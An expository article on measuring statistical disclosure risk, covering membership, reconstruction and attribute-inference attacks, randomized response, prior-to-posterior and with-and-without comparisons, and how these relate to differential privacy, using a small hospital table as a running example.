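# Membership, reconstruction and re-identification attacks as measures of disclosure, and their relation to differential privacy

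## Background: releases, attackers and what they can learn

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual for national statistical offices, uses a broad definition of statistical disclosure, which occurs whenever someone learns from released data something they did not already know about another person or organisation. Statistical offices faced this problem first because they traditionally published tables. Hospitals, online shops and companies that train machine-learning models on personal records now face it too.

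Researchers measure disclosure risk in two ways. They either build an attack and count how often it succeeds, or prove that no attack, known or unknown, can gain more than a fixed amount. Differential privacy, the best-known guarantee of the second kind, limits how much one person's data can affect the published result. Both approaches share a few ideas, which the example of a very small hospital can illustrate.

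### A hospital table and its attackers

Suppose the hospital keeps these records.

| Name | Age | Sex | District | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 34 | F | North | No |
| Ben | 34 | M | North | Yes |
| Carla | 51 | F | South | No |
| David | 51 | M | South | No |
| Elif | 67 | F | North | Yes |
| Frank | 67 | M | South | No |

The table is the dataset, and each row is one person's record. A release is whatever the hospital publishes from the dataset. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) separates record-level releases, such as the rows above without the names, from aggregate ones. An aggregate release might be a count ("two of six patients have HIV") or a model that predicts HIV status from age, sex and district.

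A mechanism is the procedure that turns the dataset into the release. Deleting the name column is a mechanism, and so is counting. Many mechanisms involve chance. For example, the hospital could count the HIV patients, add a random number and publish "three". If it ran the same mechanism again on the same six rows, it might publish "one". *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes adding noise to the answer from changing the underlying data before anyone computes with them. It also covers the case where the data holder, here the hospital, answers a series of questions instead of publishing once.

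An attacker is anyone who uses the release to learn about a person. The attacker needs only the release and some side information, meaning whatever they know from elsewhere. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) sorts columns by their role in such an attack. Names and passport numbers identify people outright. Age, sex, job and postcode are quasi-identifiers, which may identify a person only in combination, and public lists such as electoral rolls give the same details next to names. The HIV column is a confidential attribute, which is what the attacker wants to learn. Even without names, the table has only one 67-year-old woman from the North, so a neighbour who knows Elif's age, address and hospital stay can find her row.

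The count alone can also reveal a person's HIV status. Suppose an attacker knows everyone's status except Elif's. One of the other five people has HIV and the hospital has published a count of two, so the attacker can infer that Elif has HIV. An informed attacker, who knows every record except the target's, is rare in practice. Kulynych and colleagues still assume this attacker, because a limit that holds against it also holds against attackers who know less.

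Attackers may want four different things from the table:

- In membership inference, the attacker decides whether Elif's record is in it at all.
- In reconstruction, the attacker works back from published statistics to the rows, or to large parts of them.
- In re-identification, the attacker puts a name to a nameless row.
- In attribute inference, the attacker knows who the target is and guesses her entry in the HIV column.

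One kind of disclosure can occur without another. An attacker who knows only that a patient is 51 and lives in the South cannot tell Carla's row from David's, but still learns the patient's status because both rows read "No". Domingo-Ferrer regards membership as the weakest of these disclosures, with an exception that is important in medicine. If the hospital's table covered only HIV patients, finding out that Elif was in it would reveal her diagnosis, even if the table had no HIV column. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the similar example of a study of patients with a rare disease.

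### Prior, posterior and odds

Attackers seldom become certain of a fact about a person. They start with some probability that the fact is true, called the prior, and revise it after seeing the release. The revised probability is called the posterior. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) gives two common priors: 50%, for an attacker with no idea either way, and the prevalence of the condition in the population, which is often public.

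Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) has a racehorse at 7 to 5, whose chance of winning is 7/12. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. In its usual form the rule reads

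$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}.$$

The same formula holds for "not H". Dividing one by the other cancels P(E), the awkward term, and leaves

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the attacker's odds unchanged. The formula separates what the attacker already believed (the prior odds) from what the release added (the likelihood ratio), so two attackers with very different suspicions about Elif can agree on the likelihood ratio.

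### Randomized response

In *Randomized Response* (1965), the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a survey method for embarrassing questions, which people tend to refuse to answer or to lie about. His method lets them give an answer that reveals less, even to the interviewer. Each interviewee gets a spinner that points to group A with probability p and to group B otherwise. They spin it out of the interviewer's sight and say only whether it points to their own group. Warner pointed out that a simpler scheme, in which the spinner points to "true" or "false" and the interviewee makes a true or false statement accordingly, has the same mathematics.

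Suppose p = 3/4 and the question is whether the person has HIV. The interviewer is the attacker, and the release is the one-word answer. Someone with HIV says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone without it says "yes" with probability 1/4. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 for a "yes" and 1/3 for a "no".

| Prior | Prior odds | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 to 99, about 3% | 1 to 297, about 0.3% |
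| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9, 25% | 1 to 27, about 3.6% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1, 75% | 1 to 3, 25% |

Counting people gives the same result as the middle row. Of 1,000 people, 100 have the condition, and 75 of them say "yes". Of the other 900, 225 say "yes". So 75 of the 300 people who say "yes", or a quarter, have the condition.

The interviewer's odds triple whatever the prior was, because the factor of 3 depends only on the spinner. If p were 1/2, the factor would be 1 and the interviewer would learn nothing from the answers, while at p = 1 the method is an ordinary survey. Warner saw p as dividing the burden of cooperation, which shifts from the interviewee to the interviewer as p falls from 1 towards 1/2.

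The interviewer can still estimate how common the condition is. If a share π of people have it, the expected share of yeses is ¾π + ¼(1 − π) = ¼ + ½π. Doubling the observed share and subtracting one half therefore gives an estimate of π. If 30% say yes, the estimated prevalence is 10%. This method needs a larger sample than truthful answers would. Warner calculated that when half the population has the condition, p = 3/4 takes about 400 people to match the precision of 100 truthful answers.

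But people do not always answer truthfully when asked directly, which is why Warner used the spinner. In one of his comparisons, 60% of the population belongs to group A, the sample is 1,000, and a tenth of group A lies when asked directly. The direct survey then underestimates group A's share by six percentage points on average. The mean squared error of randomized response is 40% of the direct survey's with p = 0.7, but 1.62 times the direct survey's with p = 0.6. Warner's calculation assumes that everyone follows the spinner's instructions honestly, an assumption he left to be tested by experiment.

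Repeating the question weakens the protection. If the interviewer asks again and the interviewee spins again, two yeses multiply the odds by 9, so a prior of 10% becomes 50%. A third yes raises the probability to 75%.

### True positives, false positives and rare conditions

An interviewer who takes "yes" to mean "has HIV" is in effect running a diagnostic test. The true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 75%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the test flags, here 25%. Doctors call one minus this rate specificity. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

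De Fondeville treats membership attacks in the same way. The mechanism ran on the dataset either with or without the target's record. The attacker computes a score from the release and declares "member" when the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a non-member declared a member, and a false negative is a member the attacker misses. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, so varying the threshold gives one attack a range of error-rate pairs. Which pair suits the attacker depends on how much each kind of error matters to them.

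Neither rate gives the probability that a positive result is right, which is what an attacker or a worried patient would want to know. That probability also depends on the prior, and for rare conditions it is often low. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats an example from Germany's public health institute about rapid coronavirus tests with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, the test detects 4 of them and also flags 2% of the 9,995 healthy people, about 200. Only 4 of about 204 positives, or 2.0%, are right. If 1,000 in 10,000 are infected, the likelihood ratio is still 40, but 81.6% of positives are right.

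For membership attacks, *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) builds the prior in through γ, the number of non-members for each member among the people the attacker might test. The share of positives that are right is then

$$\frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate} + \gamma \times \text{false positive rate}}.$$

With equal numbers of members and non-members, γ is 1 and a mediocre attack looks respectable. With 1,999 non-members for each member, the figures are the same as in the coronavirus example. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) argues that much of the research on attacks against machine-learning models ignores this. Most of the papers plot true positive rates against false positive rates, and a reader could in principle use these curves to work out the share of positives that are correct for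 any prior. But the papers draw the curves in a way that makes it impossible to read off the points where most positives are correct.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) examines LiRA, an attack that compares a model's behaviour on a record with the behaviour of stand-in models the attacker has trained with and without that record. When the attacker could tune the decision threshold on the target model, every record flagged as a member was one, whatever the prior probability of membership. When the attacker had to set the threshold using the stand-in models and members were scarce, a substantial share of the flagged records were not members, so any one person flagged could plausibly deny having been in the data.

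A low rate in the general population gives Elif limited protection, because the relevant prior is the attacker's own. A neighbour who saw her in the waiting room would start from a higher one. If that prior is 50%, a likelihood ratio of 40 raises it to nearly 98%. Evidence can also accumulate. Maguire and Looi (2024), in *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry*, consider a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. One positive result means a 9% chance of disease, and a second raises it to 91%. This calculation assumes that the second test errs independently of the first, since a second positive result adds no evidence if it only repeats the first test's error.

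### Two traditions

People with data to publish began measuring attacks to find out how exposed the data was. They pick a release, imagine or build an attacker, and report how often the attacker succeeds. The practice of proving limits on attacks comes from cryptography, where a definition of security has to cover every opponent, whatever they know and however they compute. Dwork and colleagues applied that standard to published statistics. The review *Anonymization* covers attacks on records and on aggregate data, then presents differential privacy as a theory for releasing aggregates.

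For a single randomized response, measuring disclosure by attack and bounding it by proof give the same number. If we ask 1,000 people with the condition and 1,000 without it, about 750 and 250 of them, respectively, will say "yes", a measured ratio of 3. The spinner's probabilities prove that no attack can exceed this ratio, since an attacker sees only "yes" or "no". A trained model may consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can list every model that training could have produced. For such a model, the measured ratio covers only the attacks that someone thought to try, and the proven limit may be well above what any attacker can achieve.

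## Measuring disclosure as a change from prior to posterior

One answer given using the spinner multiplies or divides the interviewer's odds by 3, and that factor fully describes its effect. A table or a trained model shifts an attacker's beliefs about many people at once, by different amounts, so comparing two releases requires choosing how to summarize those shifts.

### Uncertainty before and after a release

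Duncan and Lambert, in *Disclosure-Limited Data Dissemination* (1986), developed a general method for statistical agencies. They started from Tore Dalenius's definition, under which a release discloses something if a user can determine a value about a person more accurately with it than without it. Almost every release does this to some extent, so Duncan and Lambert concluded that agencies can limit disclosure but cannot eliminate it.

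The attacker holds a probability distribution over the possible values of the target's secret and updates it by Bayes' rule after the release. One example is a US tax table of 224 estates worth $10 million or more, with 163 in the lowest of three size classes, 31 in the middle and 30 in the top. An attacker who knows that Veronica Berry Rich's estate is among the 224, but cannot tell it from the others, gives the three classes probabilities of 72.8%, 13.8% and 13.4% after seeing the table. If the attacker also knows that she lived in the Northeast, the row for that region changes these to 73.2%, 17.9% and 8.9%.

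An uncertainty function turns such a distribution into one number, which is larger the less the attacker knows. Duncan and Lambert derive the function from the attacker's goal. If the attacker has to name one class, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the best strategy is to name the most probable class. The uncertainty is then the expected loss, which is one minus the largest probability, or 0.272 for the national table. If the attacker has to state a whole distribution, and the loss is larger the less probability it gave to the true class, the uncertainty function can be Shannon entropy.

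An agency can then set a minimum for the uncertainty that remains after the release, or a maximum for the reduction in uncertainty, measured either as an amount or as a share of the original uncertainty. If the attacker had thought the three classes equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty would have been 0.667, and the table would have cut it by 0.394, or 59%. The reduction can be negative, because a surprising release can leave an attacker less sure than before.

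Uncertainty functions measure only how concentrated a distribution is, so an attacker who is confidently wrong counts as well informed. Duncan and Lambert discuss this apparent flaw and argue that an agency should also avoid misleading its users about people, and so should limit confident conclusions whether or not they are correct.

They also show that merging categories, a standard protective step, can increase disclosure. Suppose 2% of people are in a rare category A and 18% are in category B. The agency worries that publishing the 2% would make an attacker too sure that the target is not in A, so it publishes only the combined 20%. The attacker divides the 20% in proportion to their prior beliefs. If they had thought B 19 times as likely as A, they now give A a probability of 1%, which makes them more sure that the target is not in A than the 2% in the full table would have.

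### Why the posterior is not enough

The uncertainty left after a release is the simplest of these quantities to compute, but it mixes what the release revealed with what the attacker already knew. The usual reference for this objection is McClure and Reiter's *Differential privacy and statistical disclosure risk measures* (2012). *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the argument that posterior probabilities are insufficient because they leave out the attacker's prior knowledge. For example, an attacker who was already 90% sure of Elif's diagnosis is still 90% sure after an irrelevant release, while a "yes" from the spinner raises a prior of 1% to only 3%. Judged by posteriors, the irrelevant release looks far more dangerous than the "yes", although it revealed nothing about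 her diagnosis.

In simulations, McClure and Reiter generated differentially private synthetic data at several values of ε and computed the posterior probability of each true value under assumptions about what attackers know. These probabilities could be small even when ε was large and the guarantee therefore weak. They also depended heavily on the particular values in the data, which a differential privacy guarantee does not depend on.

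A simulation in *Bayesian Estimation of Disclosure Risks for Multiply Imputed, Synthetic Data* (Reiter, Wang and Zhang, 2014) shows how much the assumed prior can matter. The dataset has 1,000 records with four yes/no variables, which allow 16 combinations. Of these records, 999 are spread at random over 15 combinations, and the last record has the sixteenth. The attacker knows the 999 records, considers all 16 combinations equally likely for the last one, and sees five synthetic datasets. One version of the synthesizer almost never produced a combination missing from the real data, and it gave the last record no protection. Another version produced such combinations fairly often, and the risk was much lower.

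An attacker could reasonably have started with a different prior, though. None of the 999 known records has the sixteenth combination, so a prior based on them would give it a probability close to zero, and the posterior would generally be close to zero too. That low posterior would come from the attacker's prior, but an agency could easily mistake it for a property of the synthetic data.

*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) compares the posterior alone to a patient's overall chance of dying, and the change from prior to posterior to the effect of a treatment on that chance. To isolate the effect of a release, analysts usually subtract the prior from the posterior or divide the posterior by the prior. Both methods use what the attacker knew without the release as the baseline, but other baselines are possible, such as a release computed without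 the target's data.

### Additive advantage and log-odds change

*Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) defines two measures of disclosure, one based on subtraction and the other on ratios. In its setting, everyone's features, such as age and district, are public, and the attacker tries to guess each person's secret label, such as HIV status. The attacker also knows how labels relate to features in the population, which gives a prior p₀ for each person's label. After the release, this prior becomes a posterior p₁.

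The expected additive advantage is a difference between two success rates, each for the best possible attacker:

$$\text{Adv} = \max_{A} P[A(\text{features}, \text{release}) \text{ is right}] - \max_{A} P[A(\text{features}) \text{ is right}].$$

"Right" here means guessing the label of a person picked at random from the dataset. The individual version holds one person's features fixed. For a yes/no label the best attacker always guesses the more probable answer, so the individual advantage is

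$$E[\max(p_1, 1-p_1)] - \max(p_0, 1-p_0),$$

where E averages over the releases that might appear. This is the average reduction in Duncan and Lambert's uncertainty for an attacker who has to name one answer. It cannot be negative, since an attacker can always ignore the release.

The log-odds change belongs to one person and one particular release:

$$I = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = \ln\frac{P(\text{release} \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{release} \mid \text{no})}.$$

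The second equality is Bayes' rule, and it holds when people's labels are independent of each other given their features. Definitions of privacy from 2003 to 2005 used a measure of this type. The change in log-odds is large whenever either answer's probability changes by a large factor, whereas a plain ratio of probabilities can stay close to 1. For example, if a probability rises from 90% to 99%, the ratio is only 1.1, but the chance that the attacker is wrong has fallen tenfold. The odds rise from 9 to 99, a factor of 11.

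Additive advantage and the change in log-odds give different results for randomized response. Suppose 1,000 people, 100 of whom have HIV, answer using the 3/4 spinner. Without the survey, the attacker's best strategy is to guess "no" for everyone, which is right 900 times. A "yes" raises the probability of HIV only from 10% to 25%, so guessing "no" for everyone is still the best strategy and the additive advantage is zero. But a "yes" also triples the odds of HIV, which is a log-odds change of 1.10.

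Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the general formula. If the mechanism flips each label with probability f, the individual advantage is

$$\min(p_0, 1-p_0) - f \quad \text{when } f \le p_0 \le 1-f,$$

and zero otherwise. With f = 1/4, a person with a prior of 50% has an advantage of 0.25, one with a prior of 30% has 0.05, and everyone below 25% or above 75% has none. In the middle range the best attacker believes the noisy label, and outside it the best attacker disregards the noisy label altogether.

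But a release that never changes the best guess can still hurt people. Suppose an insurer refuses anyone whose chance of having HIV is 20% or more. Before the survey it accepts all 1,000 people. Afterwards it refuses the 300 who said "yes", 225 of whom do not have HIV. This insurer behaves as if missing a case were four times as bad as wrongly refusing someone. With that weighting, its expected loss falls from 0.4 to 0.325 per person, so Duncan and Lambert's method registers a disclosure, whereas it gave zero when both mistakes were treated as equally bad.

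### Randomized response against group averages

Advertising systems have hidden labels another way, by dividing people at random into groups of k and publishing the share of positive labels in each group, such as the share who bought something after clicking on an advertisement. Busa-Fekete and colleagues cite Google's Privacy Sandbox and Apple's SKAdNetwork as examples. The method adds no noise to the shares, so it offers no differential privacy guarantee, which leaves open whether it protects people.

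In a group of eight people, each person's label is equally likely to be yes or no. An attacker who learns that six of the eight labels are yes raises the probability that any given member has a yes label from 1/2 to 6/8.

| Positive labels in the group | Chance | Posterior for each member | Size of log-odds change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70/256 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 or 5 | 112/256 | 37.5% or 62.5% | 0.51 |
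| 2 or 6 | 56/256 | 25% or 75% | 1.10 |
| 1 or 7 | 16/256 | 12.5% or 87.5% | 1.95 |
| 0 or 8 | 2/256 | 0% or 100% | infinite |

The additive advantage is 0.137, against 0.25 for the spinner, and for 93% of groups the log-odds change is no larger than the spinner's. But in the last row, all members of the group have the same label, so the average reveals everyone's label. The posterior odds are then 1 to 0 or 0 to 1, and their logarithm is infinite. The log of the likelihood ratio is also infinite, because an average of 100% has probability zero if even one member's label is "no".

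If two groups of eight in every 256 have labels that are all alike, a million people, who make 125,000 groups, would include about 980 such uniform groups, exposing the labels of some 7,800 people with certainty. When the two labels are equally likely, larger groups nearly eliminate the problem. With groups of 20, the expected number of uniform groups among a million people is about 0.1. Larger groups help much less when positive labels are rare. If 6.25% of labels are positive, about 60% of groups of eight contain no positive label, and neither do more than a quarter of groups of 20. In nearly all of these uniform groups, the attacker becomes certain of a "no" that was already very likely. The log-odds change is still infinite, although most people would mind this much less than having a "yes" exposed. Busa-Fekete and colleagues acknowledge that their measures treat the two labels alike,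 while in click prediction the rarer label is usually the more revealing.

They tested both mechanisms on four datasets. Higgs contains 11 million simulated particle collisions, and the task is to tell those that produce Higgs bosons from the rest. Its two labels are fairly balanced. KDD12 comes from a 2012 contest on predicting clicks on advertisements, and its positive labels are rare. They made the other two datasets by drawing priors at random, evenly between 0 and 1 for one and from a distribution concentrated near 6% for the other. For Higgs and KDD12, they estimated each prior with a neural network trained on the true labels. They also tested averages with random noise added, which do satisfy differential privacy.

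Their plots put each person's prior on one axis and posterior on the other. A point on the diagonal means that nothing was disclosed about that person. In randomized response, each noisy label multiplies or divides the odds by the same factor, so every point lies on one of two curves that form a spindle around the diagonal. Plain averaging scatters points through the spindle's interior and puts some on the outer edges of the plot, where the posterior is 0 or 1. Noisy averages scatter in the same way but never reach the edges. Plain averaging put many more points on the edges for the datasets with rare positive labels.

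Differential privacy expresses the factor as e^ε, so the 3/4 spinner has ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. At ε = 1, randomized response keeps the true label with probability 73%. An earlier result showed that no mechanism with this guarantee for labels can have an additive advantage above 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.46 at ε = 1. On one of their datasets, Busa-Fekete and colleagues found an advantage of 0.00095 for randomized response, nearly 500 times smaller. Part of the gap arises because the bound is loose. Their own formula for two labels gives at most 0.23 at ε = 1, and only when the prior is 50%. The rest comes from the data, because only people whose priors lie between 27% and 73% contribute to the advantage, and in many datasets the features already determine most labels.

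The comparison also has to include how useful the protected data are. The researchers trained models on each mechanism's output and measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With ε = 1 and groups of eight, randomized response, plain averaging and noisy averaging gave about the same AUC on Higgs. Their additive advantages were also similar, but their log-odds changes differed sharply. Randomized response kept the change at 1 for everyone, while plain averaging had a tail of extreme values, especially on KDD12.

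Across all settings, randomized response had the best accuracy for a given log-odds change, and on additive advantage the mechanisms roughly tied. The researchers plotted the 98th percentile of the log-odds change because the largest values for plain averaging were infinite. This choice favours averaging, since it drops the worst 2% of cases, but averaging still did worse. The likely reason is that points inside the spindle carry less information. They reveal less to the attacker but are also less useful for training the model, so averaging loses accuracy on most people without lowering the risk for the most exposed.

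These results assume that the records are independent draws from one population, that the estimated priors are right, and that nobody publishes the same data twice. An attacker with side information can do much better. Someone who knows seven labels in a group of eight can always work out the last one from the average, just as the attacker in the hospital example could work out Elif's status from the count. Busa-Fekete and colleagues say that such cases need a more general concept, like differential privacy.

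In later work, *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) uses label guessing to test a trained model's differential privacy guarantee. It draws a substitute label for each record from the predictions of another model, which can be an earlier checkpoint of the model being tested, so the test requires no extra training. The attacker's accuracy then gives a lower bound on the privacy parameters, which weakens if the substitute labels follow a different distribution from the real ones. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, and Sørensen and colleagues instead bound the ratio of posterior to prior for an attacker trying to decide whether someone is in a dataset.

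### Publishing a few records in full

Additive measures of disclosure can be small even when a mechanism deliberately exposes people's records. Dwork and colleagues imagine a mechanism that goes through a dataset and publishes each record in full, name included, with some small probability s. If two neighbouring datasets differ only in whether they include Elif's record, the mechanism's outputs on them differ only when it picks her. The statistical difference between the outputs, which is the largest gap in the probability of any set of outputs, is therefore just s.

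Suppose a mechanism publishes each record in a dataset of a million with probability s = 1/1,000. An attacker guessing a yes/no label gains only on the roughly 1,000 people whose records are published, so the average additive advantage is at most 0.0005. That is about half the 0.00095 that Busa-Fekete and colleagues found for randomized response, under which nobody's odds change by more than a factor of 2.7. Publishing 1,000 complete records therefore ranks as safer than randomized response by additive advantage, even though the log-odds change is infinite for each person whose record is published. The mechanism also fails differential privacy for every finite ε, because an output containing a given person's record is possible with her data and impossible without it.

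Dwork and colleagues explain why requiring a much smaller value of the additive measure does not work. Any dataset of n records can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time, in at most n steps. If each step changes the output probabilities by much less than 1/n, even completely different datasets give nearly the same output, and the release is useless. A useful release therefore has to allow a difference of around 1/n per person, which lets a mechanism publish one complete record, on average, each time it runs. They call it "unpalatable" to sacrifice a few individuals in this way, and use this to justify a multiplicative measure.

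### When an average is the right summary

Some harms add up across people. A company that guesses which of a million customers are pregnant, to send them advertisements, gains from the total number of right guesses and cares little about which customers it guesses correctly. An advantage of 0.00095 means 950 extra right guesses per million, and an advantage of 0.46 would mean 460,000. The average advantage is a direct measure of what this kind of attacker gains and of the risk to a typical person.

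The average is also useful when everyone's log-odds change is limited, as under randomized response at ε = 1. It then shows how much the permitted loss matters given what attackers could already predict. Without such a limit, the average should be reported with a measure of the extremes. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest treating the probability of a very large log-odds change like the probability of a system failure and keeping it tiny, since a modern system may create billions of groups.

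The log-odds change has critics too. Kazan and colleagues quote an argument that people should care about absolute risk, because a small increase matters a great deal to someone whose secret is already likely to come out, while even a large relative increase may not matter if the probability stays low. For example, few people would notice if a prior of one in a million tripled to three in a million.

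Kazan and colleagues answer with a formula that connects the two scales. If the odds can change by a factor of at most e^ε, the probability can rise by at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon/2} + 1},$$

and the largest rise occurs at a prior of 1/(1 + e^{ε/2}). For the 3/4 spinner this is a rise of 27 percentage points, from 37% to 63%. At a prior of 10% a "yes" adds 15 points, and at 0.1% it adds 0.2. A limit on the factor therefore also limits the absolute change for every person, whereas a limit on the average absolute change, as the published records show, does not limit the factor for anyone.

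Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, use this dependence on the prior to choose ε. The agency first decides the highest posterior risk it would accept for each prior risk. It might accept a tenfold increase from 0.1%, because the result is still only 1%, but insist on a much smaller factor for someone whose prior is 40%. These decisions determine a single ε for the release.

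## Which comparison counts as a disclosure

A measure that starts from the attacker's prior counts everything the attacker learned from a release, including facts about people in general. In de Fondeville's example, an attacker wonders whether Alice, a long-term smoker, has lung cancer, and then reads a study establishing that smoking causes the disease. The attacker now thinks Alice is more likely to be ill, so the log-odds change is positive. By that measure, the study disclosed something about her even though she took no part in it.

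A before-and-after comparison, also called prior-to-posterior, compares the attacker's prior with the posterior. A with-and-without comparison, also called posterior-to-posterior, compares the posterior the attacker reaches when the data include a person's record with the posterior the attacker would reach if that record were removed first. In this example, Alice suffered a disclosure by the before-and-after comparison but not by the with-and-without comparison.

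### Dalenius's aim

Dalenius's 1977 definition of disclosure, from which Duncan and Lambert started, compares someone's knowledge of a person before and after a release, and counts a disclosure if the release makes that knowledge more accurate. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), written for US government agencies, reprints the definition. The person a disclosure is about does not have to be in the data. Dalenius distinguished a total population, such as all Swedish citizens, from the part that a survey can reach, such as those living in Sweden, and his definition covers both, so a survey of Swedes at home can disclose information about a Swede abroad.

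The American working group adopted this definition to describe disclosures and did not want agencies to try to eliminate them. It warned that requiring zero risk would end a large proportion of the releases agencies were then making.

Computer scientists later treated the definition as a goal. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, state it as follows: access to a statistical database should not enable anyone to learn something about an individual that they could not learn without access. Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, had already shown in 2006 that no useful release can meet this goal. The argument has four premises:

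1. A useful release lets its readers learn something about the data that they could not have predicted.
2. The data contain a secret about someone that the attacker can neither guess beforehand nor work out from the release alone.
3. The attacker may hold any side information that does not give the secret away by itself.
4. Some piece of side information ties the secret to the unpredictable part of the release, so that the attacker can work out the secret from the two together.

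Every useful release therefore lets some possible attacker learn a secret that they could not have learned otherwise.

Dwork's example is the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose that exact heights are secret and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker learns little about her height from this alone, but can calculate it exactly after looking up the average. This works even if she is not in the database and is not Lithuanian.

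Premise 4 is the one that needs a proof, because the height example relies on a convenient relation between a person's height and an average. The method for a general secret is easiest to see with a single yes/no fact. Suppose the hospital is about to publish its number of HIV patients, and the attacker thinks the number is equally likely to be odd or even, whether or not Elif has HIV. Someone who has seen the records tells the attacker that Elif has HIV if the number is even and does not if it is odd. This does not change the attacker's probability that Elif has HIV. When the hospital publishes "two", the attacker learns that she does.

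A secret that takes ℓ yes/no digits to write down needs ℓ unpredictable digits to hide it. Dwork and Naor extract these from the answers that the release makes available, which have to be hard to guess: the attacker's best guess at the whole set must be right with a probability below 2^(−3ℓ), by some margin. The side information is the secret, masked with the extracted digits. An attacker who has both the release and the side information then has a better chance of naming the secret than anyone with the side information alone, by at least

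$$1 - (\gamma + \mu + \eta + 2^{-\ell}).$$

Here γ is the chance that the dataset contains no secret of that length, μ is the highest chance of success for an attacker who has the release but no side information, and η measures how far the extracted digits are from perfectly random. With γ and μ at 1%, η at 0.1% and a secret of 20 digits, the gap is about 98 percentage points. The attack still works on noisy answers if most of them are correct, because the side information can include an error-correcting hint that lets every attacker with roughly the right answers recover the same digits.

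### Testing the premises

The premise that published data should be useful is hard to give up. A blank page or a string of random numbers meets Dalenius's aim, but nobody would collect data to publish either. Dwork points out that encryption meets a very similar standard, under which an eavesdropper learns nothing from the coded message that they could not learn without it. Encryption can do this because only the intended recipient has the key. A published table has no key, so any reader may be the attacker.

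The premise that a secret exists serves only to rule out trivial cases. If the attacker could guess the secret without the release, there would be nothing to protect, and if the release alone revealed it, the disclosure would be obvious without a theorem.

The premise about side information is the most open to doubt. In the proof, someone who has seen the whole dataset gives the attacker a clue made to fit this particular release, and Dwork and Naor themselves call the attacker "arguably contrived". It is also hard to see how anyone would learn that Terry Gross is two inches below the Lithuanian average without learning her height. The theorem shows that such an attacker can exist for each mechanism, but not how many real attackers come close. An agency could therefore keep a weaker form of Dalenius's aim by promising that nobody whose side information is limited to a stated list will learn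 anything about anyone. It would then have to justify the list, taking into account whatever other organisations publish later.

The smoking example needs no contrived side information, only the fact that Alice smokes, which anyone who has met her may know. The attacker does not become certain of her diagnosis, so the disclosure is weaker than the one in the theorem, but Dalenius's aim forbids any improvement in the attacker's estimate. A study that left its readers no better at estimating smokers' risks would have failed. The smoking example is therefore the better argument against the aim, and the Terry Gross example mainly shows how badly the aim can fail.

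### Removing one person's record

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, discuss a smoking study, the first Cancer Prevention Study, which followed volunteers until 1972. Insurers can use its results to charge a higher premium to a smoker born after 1972, who cannot have been a volunteer. Kifer and colleagues conclude that an unwanted inference breaches someone's privacy only if including that person's information caused it.

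Write s for the target's secret, A for the attacker's side information and R for the release. The before-and-after comparison sets P(s | A, R) against P(s | A). The with-and-without comparison sets

$$P(s \mid A, R, \text{record used}) \quad \text{against} \quad P(s \mid A, R, \text{record removed}).$$

Some versions of this comparison replace the record with a blank or a fixed substitute instead of removing it. *Differential Privacy for Statistics* (Dwork and Smith, 2009) presents differential privacy as the result of moving to this comparison from the before-and-after one.

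*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, by Ron Jarmin, John Abowd and colleagues, defends this baseline on the grounds that a person can refuse to answer a survey, or return a blank form, without anyone's help. If she considers that enough to protect her privacy, then it is fair to judge the effect of her answering by comparison with a world in which she didn't answer. The paper also compares the method to a clinical trial with a placebo group. A patient who improves after taking a drug might have improved anyway, and the placebo group shows how much of the improvement is due to the drug.

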